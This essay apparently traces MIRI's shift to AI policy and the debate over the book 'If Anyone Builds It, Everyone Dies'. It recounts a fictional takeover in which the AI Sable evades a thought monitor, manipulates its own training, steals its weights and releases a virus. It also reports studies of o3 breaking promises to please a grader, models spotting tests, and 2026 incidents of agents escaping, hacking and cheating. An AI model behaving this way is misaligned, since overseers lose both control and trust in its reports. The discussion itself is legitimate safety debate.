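Yudkowsky replied on Twitter and in notes on LessWrong that he meant states enforcing an international agreement, as they might enforce one on nuclear weapons. He was not asking individuals to attack anyone, which he thought would be wrong and would also fail to stop AI. He meant that countries should be willing to destroy a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear ones, but that no country should use nuclear weapons first.

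This is a fair reading of what he wrote, since the passage is about governments throughout. But readers on the Effective Altruism Forum quickly spotted a difficulty with it. Yudkowsky had written about countries outside the agreement, and one reader objected that bombing a country that never signed a treaty isn't enforcing the treaty. Another answered that a country openly building biological weapons could expect a military response whether or not it had signed the convention against them, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. A third pointed out that Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 without starting a war. Unlike China, however, neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons.

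One reader argued that the policy made sense if you were more than 99% sure of doom, as he took Yudkowsky to be, but was insane if you put the risk below 20%. But someone far less certain of doom could also favour a strike. Suppose it carries a 5% risk of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. In expected deaths, that equals a 2.5% risk of extinction, so someone who thought the data centre added 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction would favour bombing it. This assumes that the bombing removes the danger. The case is much weaker if it only delays the project by a year or leads its owners to build the next data centre under a mountain.

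A MIRI staff member who had helped edit the article later called the wording a mistake, because nobody had foreseen how people would take it.

### The extinction statement and the Senate

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement. The signatories agreed that the world should treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists.

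The sentence includes no proposal for dealing with the risk, so Altman could sign it and keep building AI. A signature is therefore not evidence of support for a halt. But after May 2023 it was much harder to dismiss extinction as a worry peculiar to LessWrong readers, because the people building the technology had signed the statement.

That December, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators invited sixteen people to a private forum on "doomsday scenarios". One of the guests was Malo Bourgon, who had recently succeeded Soares as MIRI's chief executive. Schumer opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. MIRI would not have predicted this question at the start of the year.

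Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, told the senators that existing AI posed no existential threat but that systems in the near future might. He asked for a government office with the power to license the most advanced AI development, and for a registry of advanced chips' locations and owners. He also proposed that the United States lead a coalition of countries that agreed not to build smarter-than-human AI, or let anyone else build it, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Countries that stayed out could not buy advanced chips or the equipment to make them. The members would explore keeping all the most advanced AI hardware in a few monitored clusters, under the same rules for every country and with no military exemption.

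He shared the aim of Yudkowsky's TIME article, but he relied on export controls and never mentioned airstrikes. This plan was easier to propose to senators, and it was plausible in 2023, when a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries controlled advanced chip production. It would work less well against a country that had learned to make its own advanced chips.

### A new strategy

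In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would take priority over research. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. MIRI said it made the change because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and because the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. In a poll the previous autumn, MIRI's researchers had given a median estimate of nine years until human-level AI.

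Bourgon still thought such policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but he recommended them because every other plan he knew of looked worse. If governments weren't ready for a halt, he wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

MIRI said it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky hoped that people would first make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and that these smarter people would then work out alignment.

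Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, published her disagreement in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and that well-tested technical arguments would do more to persuade government scientists and company leaders than philosophical ones aimed at the public. She also doubted that much regulation would pass in the next one to three years. On LessWrong, one reader compared alignment to late nineteenth-century physics, when physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a wrong assumption. Progress can look impossible until somebody drops such an assumption, but the comparison gives no reason to expect a breakthrough in alignment before superintelligence arrives.

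MIRI also started a Technical Governance Team. It began with Thiergart and the researcher Peter Barnett, and MIRI planned to have five to eight people on it by the end of the year. The team would work out how regulation could function in practice, look for weaknesses in the companies' safety policies and answer governments' requests for comment.

The communications strategy that followed in May 2024 was blunter, with its objective headed "Shut it Down". MIRI wrote that it wanted to shatter the Overton window, the range of ideas that people consider respectable at a given time. Friendly advisers had urged it to be more diplomatic, but it refused, partly because other groups were already doing that. MIRI claimed that many staff at those groups privately agreed with it and gave the public a watered-down version. It also feared that ordinary bargaining would weaken any serious law until it was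 useless, and thought politicians would pass a strong enough one only if they truly believed that their own children would otherwise die.

Under the strategy, MIRI wouldn't organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI. It hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already stretched. It also planned a short book for the general public, which came out the next year.

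A good argument for this candour is that a group asking for small measures while privately wanting a worldwide ban will lose people's trust when they find out. Nobody could accuse MIRI of hiding its aims. But its candour may hurt other groups, because opponents of a modest safety law can quote the airstrike passage and tell politicians that this is what the law's supporters really want.

### What MIRI told government agencies

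MIRI's submissions to governments are much milder in tone than its public campaign. In them, MIRI mostly asks for information and for ways to stop things in an emergency.

In March 2024 MIRI (2024) advised the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency on open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the trained system so that anyone can run or alter it. MIRI thought releasing existing models this way probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe, and acknowledged that it helped outside researchers study them. But a company can't take a model back once people have copied it. Users can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and may find new ways to make it more capable. So a developer would have to be confident about everything a model could ever be made to do, and no test could justify that confidence.

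MIRI made a similar criticism of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies, which require stricter precautions when tests show that a model has dangerous abilities. It argued that testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, set tasks that don't measure the ability they care about, or overlook ways the model could cause harm. MIRI pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had already noticed during one test that it was probably being tested. A model that can do this might behave differently when it thinks the test is over.

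In October MIRI (2024) supported a Commerce Department plan to make AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters report on their activities every quarter. MIRI wanted the owners to explain how they would shut a cluster down, from where, and who could give the order. During a fire at a data centre in France, it had taken three hours to turn off the electricity because the site had no universal cut-off.

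MIRI also warned that any fixed threshold for reporting would soon be out of date. Governments usually set these thresholds in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. MIRI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If a model takes C₀ FLOP to train today, then one of equal ability will take, after t months,

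C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take an eighth of that in two years and about 1/180 of it in five. This complicates MIRI's own proposal for a halt that could last decades. If the trend continued for that long, people could eventually train a dangerous AI on hardware that nobody would think of monitoring. A halt would slow the trend by stopping much of the research behind it, but governments would probably have to restrict research on algorithms as well as chips.

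The Technical Governance Team also sent comments to the United Nations and the White House budget office. In 2025 the Trump administration asked for ideas on AI policy, and the team's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* recommended both coordinating with China and keeping America's technological lead. The second recommendation seems at odds with MIRI's wish to stop the race, but the team's next paper justified it on the grounds that a country well ahead of its rivals can risk stopping first and use the time to negotiate.

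### Four ways the world could respond

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might deal with advanced AI and lists about 400 research questions. Barnett and Scher wrote for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not for MIRI as a whole, but MIRI shares the preference they expressed.

They favour building an off switch and then using it for a worldwide halt. In the second scenario, a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. In the third, a light-touch approach close to how things stood in 2025, governments mostly leave the companies alone. In the last, the threat of sabotage, the great powers hold one another back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. Hendrycks and two co-authors had described a version of this earlier in 2025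 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

Barnett and Scher rated the danger of four kinds of catastrophe in each:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

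Barnett and Scher called every option except the halt "reckless and dangerous". For the national project to succeed, the United States would have to stay ahead, prevent theft and sabotage, avoid a war, keep control of an intelligence explosion and then turn its lead into lasting power without becoming a tyranny. Even if it did everything else right, it could still lose control of the AI it had built. The light-touch approach has the same alignment problem, and under it companies would probably release very capable models that terrorists could use. Barnett and Scher doubted that better defences would make up for this, since it's much easier to make a biological weapon than to protect everyone from one.

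They were more interested in sabotage, which might slow AI down without an agreement. But it would require a delicate balance in security, strong enough to keep terrorists out of an AI project and weak enough for a rival government to see what the project was doing and interfere. If training came to need fewer chips, governments might not notice a dangerous project in time.

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the comparison makes the halt look better than it should, because the halt's low score for war assumes that the major powers have accepted it. If one of them refused, the others would have to either let it continue or force it to stop, and the halt would then look a lot like the threat of sabotage. Barnett and Scher did list "difficult to implement" among the halt's drawbacks, and they thought the hardest part would be winning over the main decision-makers.

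They looked for encouragement in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and in the ban on biological weapons. They conceded that neither is a close match, because AI will make people a lot of money before it becomes too dangerous to keep developing, and the same chips have many harmless uses. The biological weapons ban is also less encouraging than it sounds, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for many years.

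A halt might begin with an emergency, such as an AI escaping from its developers. Governments would deal with that first, then pause development for months or years while they set up inspections, and finally agree on a longer moratorium. Barnett and Scher thought the United States could start alone if it had a big enough lead, and that doing so would show other countries it was serious. They thought a halt in one country couldn't last because others would catch up.

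They also responded to the fear that a body powerful enough to stop AI everywhere could become a tyranny. They argued that every safe route to superintelligence involves some central control, and that a treaty binding all its members equally is less dangerous than one country gaining power over everyone else. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is coming soon. For someone who doubts that, the treaty means a sure loss of freedom to prevent a disaster that might never happen.

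### What would stop and what would not

MIRI wants to stop the development and use of general AI systems that are more capable than today's and could lead to superintelligence. The halt would cover both a model's main training and its later refinement, and would apply to armies and intelligence agencies as well as companies. Much other AI work could continue, such as narrow AI for biology and medicine, which MIRI's *Summary* of the 2025 paper gives as an example. The later draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, preserves access to current AI applications that are safe.

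MIRI rejected anything weaker because of how great it judged the danger to be. In its main explanation for newcomers, it wrote that its research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments acted aggressively and soon. At the end of 2024, it again called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" without an international suspension of frontier research.

If that is right, a law that makes companies more careful isn't enough, because careful companies don't know how to align a superintelligence either. A ban in only the United States and a few allied countries would leave everyone else free to build one. Waiting for clearer evidence is risky because nobody knows where the point of no return is, and an AI that was planning to take over would have a strong reason to hide its plans. MIRI also rejects the idea that the right people should build superintelligence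 first. In its view, it makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds a misaligned superintelligence, because neither would control it.

These arguments are consistent with one another, but each depends on alignment being nearly hopeless with current methods. Someone who shares Christiano's view that people can learn a lot from weaker systems has good reason to prefer the measures MIRI thinks inadequate. If the risk of extinction is 10% and strict testing would halve it, such testing is very valuable, and it is much easier to pass into law than a worldwide ban.

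### The removal of Sam Altman

Most effective altruists who worked on AI policy chose milder methods than MIRI's. Some advised governments, and their donors paid for fellows in congressional offices, a practice the press later criticized. Others hoped to influence the AI companies from inside. In November 2023, it briefly looked as though they had tried to take over OpenAI.

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI and had a duty to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

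Four members of OpenAI's board had voted to remove Sam Altman. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist groups. The other two were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Many investors and journalists concluded that effective altruists had tried to wreck the company out of fear of AI.

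Some evidence supports a connection. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's restraint, and Altman had tried to get her off the board because of it. She also reportedly told executives during the crisis that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission, which suggests she did not see OpenAI as an ordinary business.

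Most of the evidence suggests the board acted for other reasons. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, blamed a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Sutskever, testifying in 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, said he had sent the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who was not an effective altruist.

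It seems most likely that the directors stopped believing what Altman told them, and that fear of AI made two or three of them take that loss of trust more seriously than a normal board would have. In any case, Toner and McCauley could not have removed him without the other two votes. Nobody has produced evidence that MIRI was involved.

The episode did support MIRI's argument about financial incentives. OpenAI's founders had designed the board to put safety ahead of money, but when it first used its power, employees with valuable shares and an investor with billions of dollars at stake overruled it in less than a week. In a statement to the Senate dated a week after Altman's return, Bourgon wrote of a "nigh-insurmountable financial incentive" to keep building more capable models even when they posed severe risks.

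### California's SB 1047

The community's largest legislative campaign of these years was over a California bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Its official sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had organised the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy had been a major funder of the Center, so the bill's critics were right that effective altruist money was behind part of the campaign.

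The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, report serious incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut the model down completely. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The bill would not have stopped a company from building superintelligence, but its shutdown requirement resembled a small, local piece of MIRI's off switch.

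Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, as did rationalist writers such as Alexander and Mowshowitz. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that safety rules for AI should come from the federal government. Others worried that the bill would hurt open-weight models, because developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded and might be held responsible for how those people used them. In response, Wiener limited the shutdown rule to copies within a developer's control and dropped a proposed new regulator. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

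Both houses passed the bill by large margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security.

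Heavy lobbying by the industry may have mattered more than the reasons he gave, since most of the bill's opponents had complained that it covered too much, not too little. His point about size was still fair. Less than two weeks later, MIRI told the Commerce Department that training compute was an imperfect guide to danger, for much the same reasons. It concluded that governments should keep using the measure until they had a better one, and lower the threshold when necessary.

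## September 2025: the argument of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The short book that MIRI had been planning, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares, who was now MIRI's president, wrote it for people who had never read LessWrong. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods at all like today's, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. They don't predict when a company will build it, or that one certainly will. Much of the reasoning was already in *AGI Ruin*, but the book is less technical and has many more parables.

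### From training to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares's first premise is that people grow AI rather than design it. Engineers work out how a bridge will bear its load before they build it, but gradient descent produces a modern AI without its makers having to know how the result works. Yudkowsky and Soares think this process is closer to alchemy than to science, according to Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, an interview for the news site Semafor. The premise is an empirical claim and the least controversial one in the book, although researchers can now interpret some of what happens inside a model.

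They next argue that training an AI to do something doesn't make it want that thing, relying mainly on the comparison with evolution from *AGI Ruin*. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet some people join celibate monasteries. Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten describes their example of Mink, an imaginary chatbot that a company trains to keep users talking. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat all day and express delight. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a toy example because they expect a real AI's aims to be stranger. Mink might prefer artificial conversation partners and kill the human ones. It might find that meaningless strings of characters trigger its sense of engagement better than any conversation does, much as opioids trigger pleasure in people. Or it might come to like its partners angry, a preference as arbitrary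 as the peacock's tail. As long as the company could still retrain it, Mink would claim to want good chats.

An AI with strange aims would also need a reason to get rid of people and the ability to do it. The reason is again instrumental convergence. Soares told Albergotti that "happy, healthy, flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem". The AI might kill people as a side effect, for example by building so many factories that their waste heat boils the oceans.

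Part of the evidence for the ability concerns hardware. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a separate statement of the case, says that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, while an AI's owner can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many GPUs. But nobody has measured how much power over the world extra intelligence brings, so Yudkowsky and Soares return to analogy. In one parable, gods compete through species they have made. The other gods can't see how the god of the apes expects to win without claws, armour or poison, and the redwood-god asks which part of an ape will produce the rocket fuel to take it to the Moon.

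The middle of the book tells a story of how a takeover might happen, presented as one possibility among many. A company runs its new AI, Sable, for sixteen hours on all its GPUs to solve hard mathematics problems. The company has forbidden Sable to improve itself, and a smaller AI watches for forbidden thoughts, but Sable develops a way of thinking that the smaller AI doesn't recognise. It then manipulates its own training so that the weaker version sold to the public continues its plans. Copies of that version steal Sable's weights (the numbers that make it up), rent computers with stolen cryptocurrency and set up secret laboratories. They release a virus that feels like a light cold and, a month later, gives each victim about twelve kinds of cancer. People give Sable more and more computing power in return for cures, until it has enough to become superintelligent and no longer needs them.

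The last premise, which also appears in *AGI Ruin*, is that people get only one try. This is true almost by definition of an AI strong enough to kill everyone. Critics disagree with the book most about how much tests on weaker AIs can reveal about such a strong one's behaviour, which is an empirical question.

Alexander guessed that MIRI put the chance of extinction at 95% to 99%. If each of the argument's four premises has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all four together have a 41% chance. To reach 95%, each would need a chance of almost 99%. Other routes to the same disaster would raise the chance of extinction. Even a 41% chance would be an excellent reason not to build superintelligence, so a critic can reject the book's confidence and accept much of its advice.

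### Evolution as a comparison

The effective altruist philosopher William MacAskill published a negative review of the book on Twitter. He thought the comparison with evolution was especially weak, as Mowshowitz reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like Christiano in 2022, he thought developers had tools that evolution lacked, and he added that developers can test a model in many different situations. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed about the tools but thought they were very unlikely to be enough for companies racing to build superintelligence.

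Bensinger also restated the argument without appealing to evolution. He argued that optimising a system for success tends to give it many separate drives that together produce success in training. He added that today's models show signs of such drives, including some very odd ones, and that when companies fix a problem, they tend to mask it without removing its cause, so it can return when, for example, users write in Portuguese.

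This version is better than the parable because people can check it. Evolution proves that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this will happen when developers supervise the process.

### What models learn from rewards

MacAskill thought current AIs were imperfectly aligned but far from catastrophically misaligned. John Pressman, another critic, went further and claimed that developers had already solved the problem of getting human values into a machine, though he still expected them to fail badly overall. Today's chatbots are usually good at working out what people mean, which is a real change since 2004, when Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would hand Fred an empty box because he had asked for the wrong one.

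Bensinger answered that a chatbot only has to behave well enough to keep its users, while a superintelligence would keep finding options nobody had foreseen and would have to do what people wanted in those cases too. MacAskill had also suggested that a misaligned AI might be safe if it were risk-averse, since it could prefer a deal with people to a gamble on seizing power. Bensinger replied that leaving people in charge is also risky for the AI, because they might build one more willing to take risks.

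A model might behave well for more than one reason, so good behaviour can't settle this dispute. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's work and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A model that aims at what its developers intend and a model that aims at a good grade will act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In July 2026 researchers from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research published a way to distinguish the two kinds of model.

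Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. The researchers used training instead of putting this information in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and give the answer they think the testers want. Each copy then had to choose, in a programming task, between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

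They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in one training run. The table gives the share of trials in which each version broke its promise:

| | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The pattern also appeared in trivial choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it disagreed with users or developers. When two other parties disagreed, further training changed the models' choices much less, so the later versions hadn't simply become more suggestible. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. Its behaviour shifted by 33 percentage points according to what it believed the grader wanted, and by 86 points in a version trained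 to cheat on tests.

These o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI released, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The study still supports the book's second premise in one important respect, because the late version mostly kept its promise when it believed honesty would earn a good grade and mostly broke it otherwise. Højmark and colleagues warn that more training may not remove the problem, because training has nothing to penalise when a model correctly guesses what the grader will reward.

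But the result doesn't fit the analogy well. People and peacocks ended up with desires far removed from what evolution selected for, whereas o3 moved closer to what its training measured. The researchers also found this in a model too weak to take over anything, as the book's more optimistic critics had said people could.

### Whether gradual progress would help

MacAskill thought Yudkowsky and Soares had skipped the crucial period between roughly human ability and superintelligence. In his view, people could align or control an AI slightly below their own level, then use its labour to help align the next one, and so on. Clara Collier argued in Asterisk's *More Was Possible* that slow, continuous progress would give people more than one chance, and that the book's claims required a sudden jump in ability. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris liked much of the book but wrote in *I enjoyed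 most of IABIED* that people would have many opportunities to reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence. He thought they should put most of their effort into using them.

Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that a sudden take-off was not a key part of MIRI's case, and Sable does get stuck at around human ability for much of the story. Bensinger compared the critics to a ruler who feels safe because his general gets only one new soldier a day. Eventually the army will be big enough for a coup, and tests of the general's loyalty before that day are a poor guide to what he will do after it. Bensinger also doubted that weaker AIs could do the alignment research, because he thought an AI that wasn't clever enough to notice that its goals differed from people's probably wouldn't be clever enough to do it.

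The example of the general shows that slow progress doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that slow progress hardly helps. MacAskill made this point in a comment under Bensinger's post. MIRI says the work people can do beforehand is useful but insufficient, and MacAskill asked how anyone can be so sure that it will be insufficient, even with help from near-human AIs and any extra time people manage to gain. Bensinger answered that researchers keep producing shallow patches when they need a deep understanding of how intelligence works. That is a good reason for pessimism, but it doesn't justify near-certainty.

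Gradual progress can still be very fast. MacAskill's best guess was that once AI does all AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. Mowshowitz collected reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including one from the forecaster Eli Lifland, who moved his median date for an AI better than people at AI research from about 2030 to 2027.

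Christiano's reaction mattered more, because he had written the best-known reply to *AGI Ruin* and had done more than almost anyone to popularise the idea of a gradual take-off. According to Bensinger, even Christiano gave a sudden take-off a 30% chance in 2018. In 2022 he said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he later did.

In November 2026 Christiano spoke on three days at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Forbes Australia quoted him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. OpenAI and Apollo researchers had measured something close to this in o3. According to Mowshowitz's summary of a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano thought a takeover was possible within 6 to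 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

A pause for that purpose makes sense only if people can learn enough to align AI, as Christiano argued in 2022. But his case against Yudkowsky depended on people having time to learn from weaker systems. The faster AI improves, the less time they have, so someone who believes alignment is solvable can want a pause almost as urgently as someone who believes it is nearly hopeless.

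### Steps that critics found missing

The newsletter Changing Lanes complained in its *Book Review* that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must come to want things. But MIRI uses "want" to mean only steering towards an outcome, as a chess program steers towards a win, and an AI could do that without feeling anything.

When Changing Lanes reposted the review, it added an Anthropic experiment that counted against the review's objection. Models asked to grade transcripts gave good grades about 74% of the time when they believed a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished, but only 3% of the time when they believed a good grade would. The models apparently put sparing the author ahead of accurate grading, which looks like a want, though a kind one.

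Alexander objected that Sable's sudden rise depends on an invented technique that makes an AI much more intelligent when it runs on more GPUs. He suspected Yudkowsky and Soares of adding this to make events fit their expectations. Bensinger replied that they had based it on OpenAI's o3, which had recently done very well on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and that the field regularly advances in steps of that size. Alexander also found the hacking and the engineered virus needlessly dramatic. He thought companies would put AI in charge of more and more of the economy because it made money. If he's right, the story is unconvincing mainly because it makes a takeover look harder than it would be.

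The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that superintelligence might come fairly soon and that nobody could align it, but he thought the story depended on too many improbable events. If five steps each have a 50% chance of success, all five succeed only about 3% of the time. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz replied that Sable keeps backup plans and doesn't need any particular step to work. An AI with ten separate plans, each with a 3% chance, would succeed about a quarter of the time. This assumes that people don't shut it down after the first failure. Marcus, unlike Mowshowitz, expected them to unite and fight back.

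Marcus also thought people might win such a fight. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted the power of superintelligence more generally. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his own argument requires only that this progress continue past the human level. Alexander seems right that AI doesn't have to be good at everything to be better than people at most things. But Pinker's point about experiments is a reason to think a superintelligence might need longer to overpower everyone than its speed of thought suggests.

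One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that an AI that took control might not kill everyone, because it would run on some of the most complicated hardware people have ever made, which wears out and needs a worldwide supply chain to replace it. The AI would therefore do better to keep people contented and working. In the book's scenario, Sable does keep people alive until it can manage without them, so the disagreement is over whether an AI would ever reach that point. The reader still thought there was a major risk of people losing control.

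Other critics wanted evidence. Albergotti found the book hard to argue with partly because he saw no way to disprove it. Matthew Barnett and two co-authors, whose critics say their work will destroy the world, wrote that the title had led them to expect a book full of evidence (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025)). Researchers can't run an experiment on whether superintelligence kills everyone, but they can test the claims that lead up to that conclusion, as they did with o3. Repeated findings that models trained on rewards care about what their makers intended would undermine much of the book's case.

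### Reviews and readers

Newspaper reviewers were harsher about the authors than about their logic. Albergotti quoted Stephen Marche of the *New York Times*, who compared reading the book to being with "the most annoying students you met in college" on their first mushroom trip. Alexander, quoted on a wiki's page about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called Marche's review remarkably bad. Marche claimed that the book never defines superintelligence, but it does so on page 4. The *Times* also ran a profile, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), whose writer recalled Yudkowsky giving a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him.

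The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) countered the book's list of ignored dangers with a list of false alarms, including Malthus's predictions of overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and Yudkowsky's own warning about nanotechnology. The reviewer added, fairly, that someone who is overconfident and habitually predicts doom can still be right. Kelsey Piper similarly wrote in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that the only question that matters is whether the central claim is correct.

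The book sold well, though sales rankings don't show how many copies. Soon after publication it reached number 8 in nonfiction on Apple Books, and number 2 in Britain. Zeteo, which published Soares's 2026 essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, called it a *New York Times* bestseller. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post for the first anniversary, lists Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio among the people who had praised the book, and reports that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. None of this shows how many politicians read the book or changed their minds.

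The anniversary post also reviews what AI had done since publication. By March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack at the level of a national government. In May AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI, and in July they hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe groups of agents that cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. This fits Omohundro's 2008 prediction that AIs with many different goals would seek resources. It also makes one chapter of the book look dated, since Yudkowsky and Soares took care there to explain how an AI could escape from careful guards. Still, people survived these failures and could investigate them, so the world did get some warning.

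The authors didn't become more hopeful. In October 2026 Soares said there was a more than 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade, and that he hadn't paid into his retirement account for ten years (IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026)). He also said he didn't think extinction was inevitable. His figure is hard to compare with the much higher ones MIRI has given, because it covers only a decade and allows for the chance that governments will stop AI first.

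### Arguing over the remedy

The book ends with a call for a worldwide ban on further progress towards superintelligence, with military strikes as the last resort against countries that defy it. MacAskill thought such a ban was extremely unlikely and could do harm if it stopped the leading companies while others caught up. He preferred what he called "everything and the kitchen sink", many technical and political measures that would each help a little. He also worried that the book would put off potential allies. The year before, he had tried to persuade a potential donor to fund AI safety work. The donor was rich enough to double charitable spending on it, but refused because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a big part of the reason.

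Bensinger first thought MacAskill was telling governments to let companies race. MacAskill denied this and said he supported monitoring computing power and measures to slow an intelligence explosion. He put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%. Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident in his reading, but thought the review would have misled most readers the same way. Shlegeris told him that Yudkowsky and Soares had brought this on themselves by choosing to defend the claim that extinction is overwhelmingly likely, when a much weaker claim would have supported many of the same policies.

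Alexander had a different complaint about the treaty. He accepted that the major powers could enforce a ban they had agreed on, since they had done this with other weapons, but he wanted to know how to get them to agree, and the book offered much less on that. It asked leaders to announce that they would stop if other countries did, and everyone else to talk to people, protest and vote. Alexander thought this was a long shot, but he remembered telling Yudkowsky fifteen years earlier that writing Harry Potter fan fiction might not be the best use of his time, and he still meets students working on AI safety who admit in private that the story got them started.

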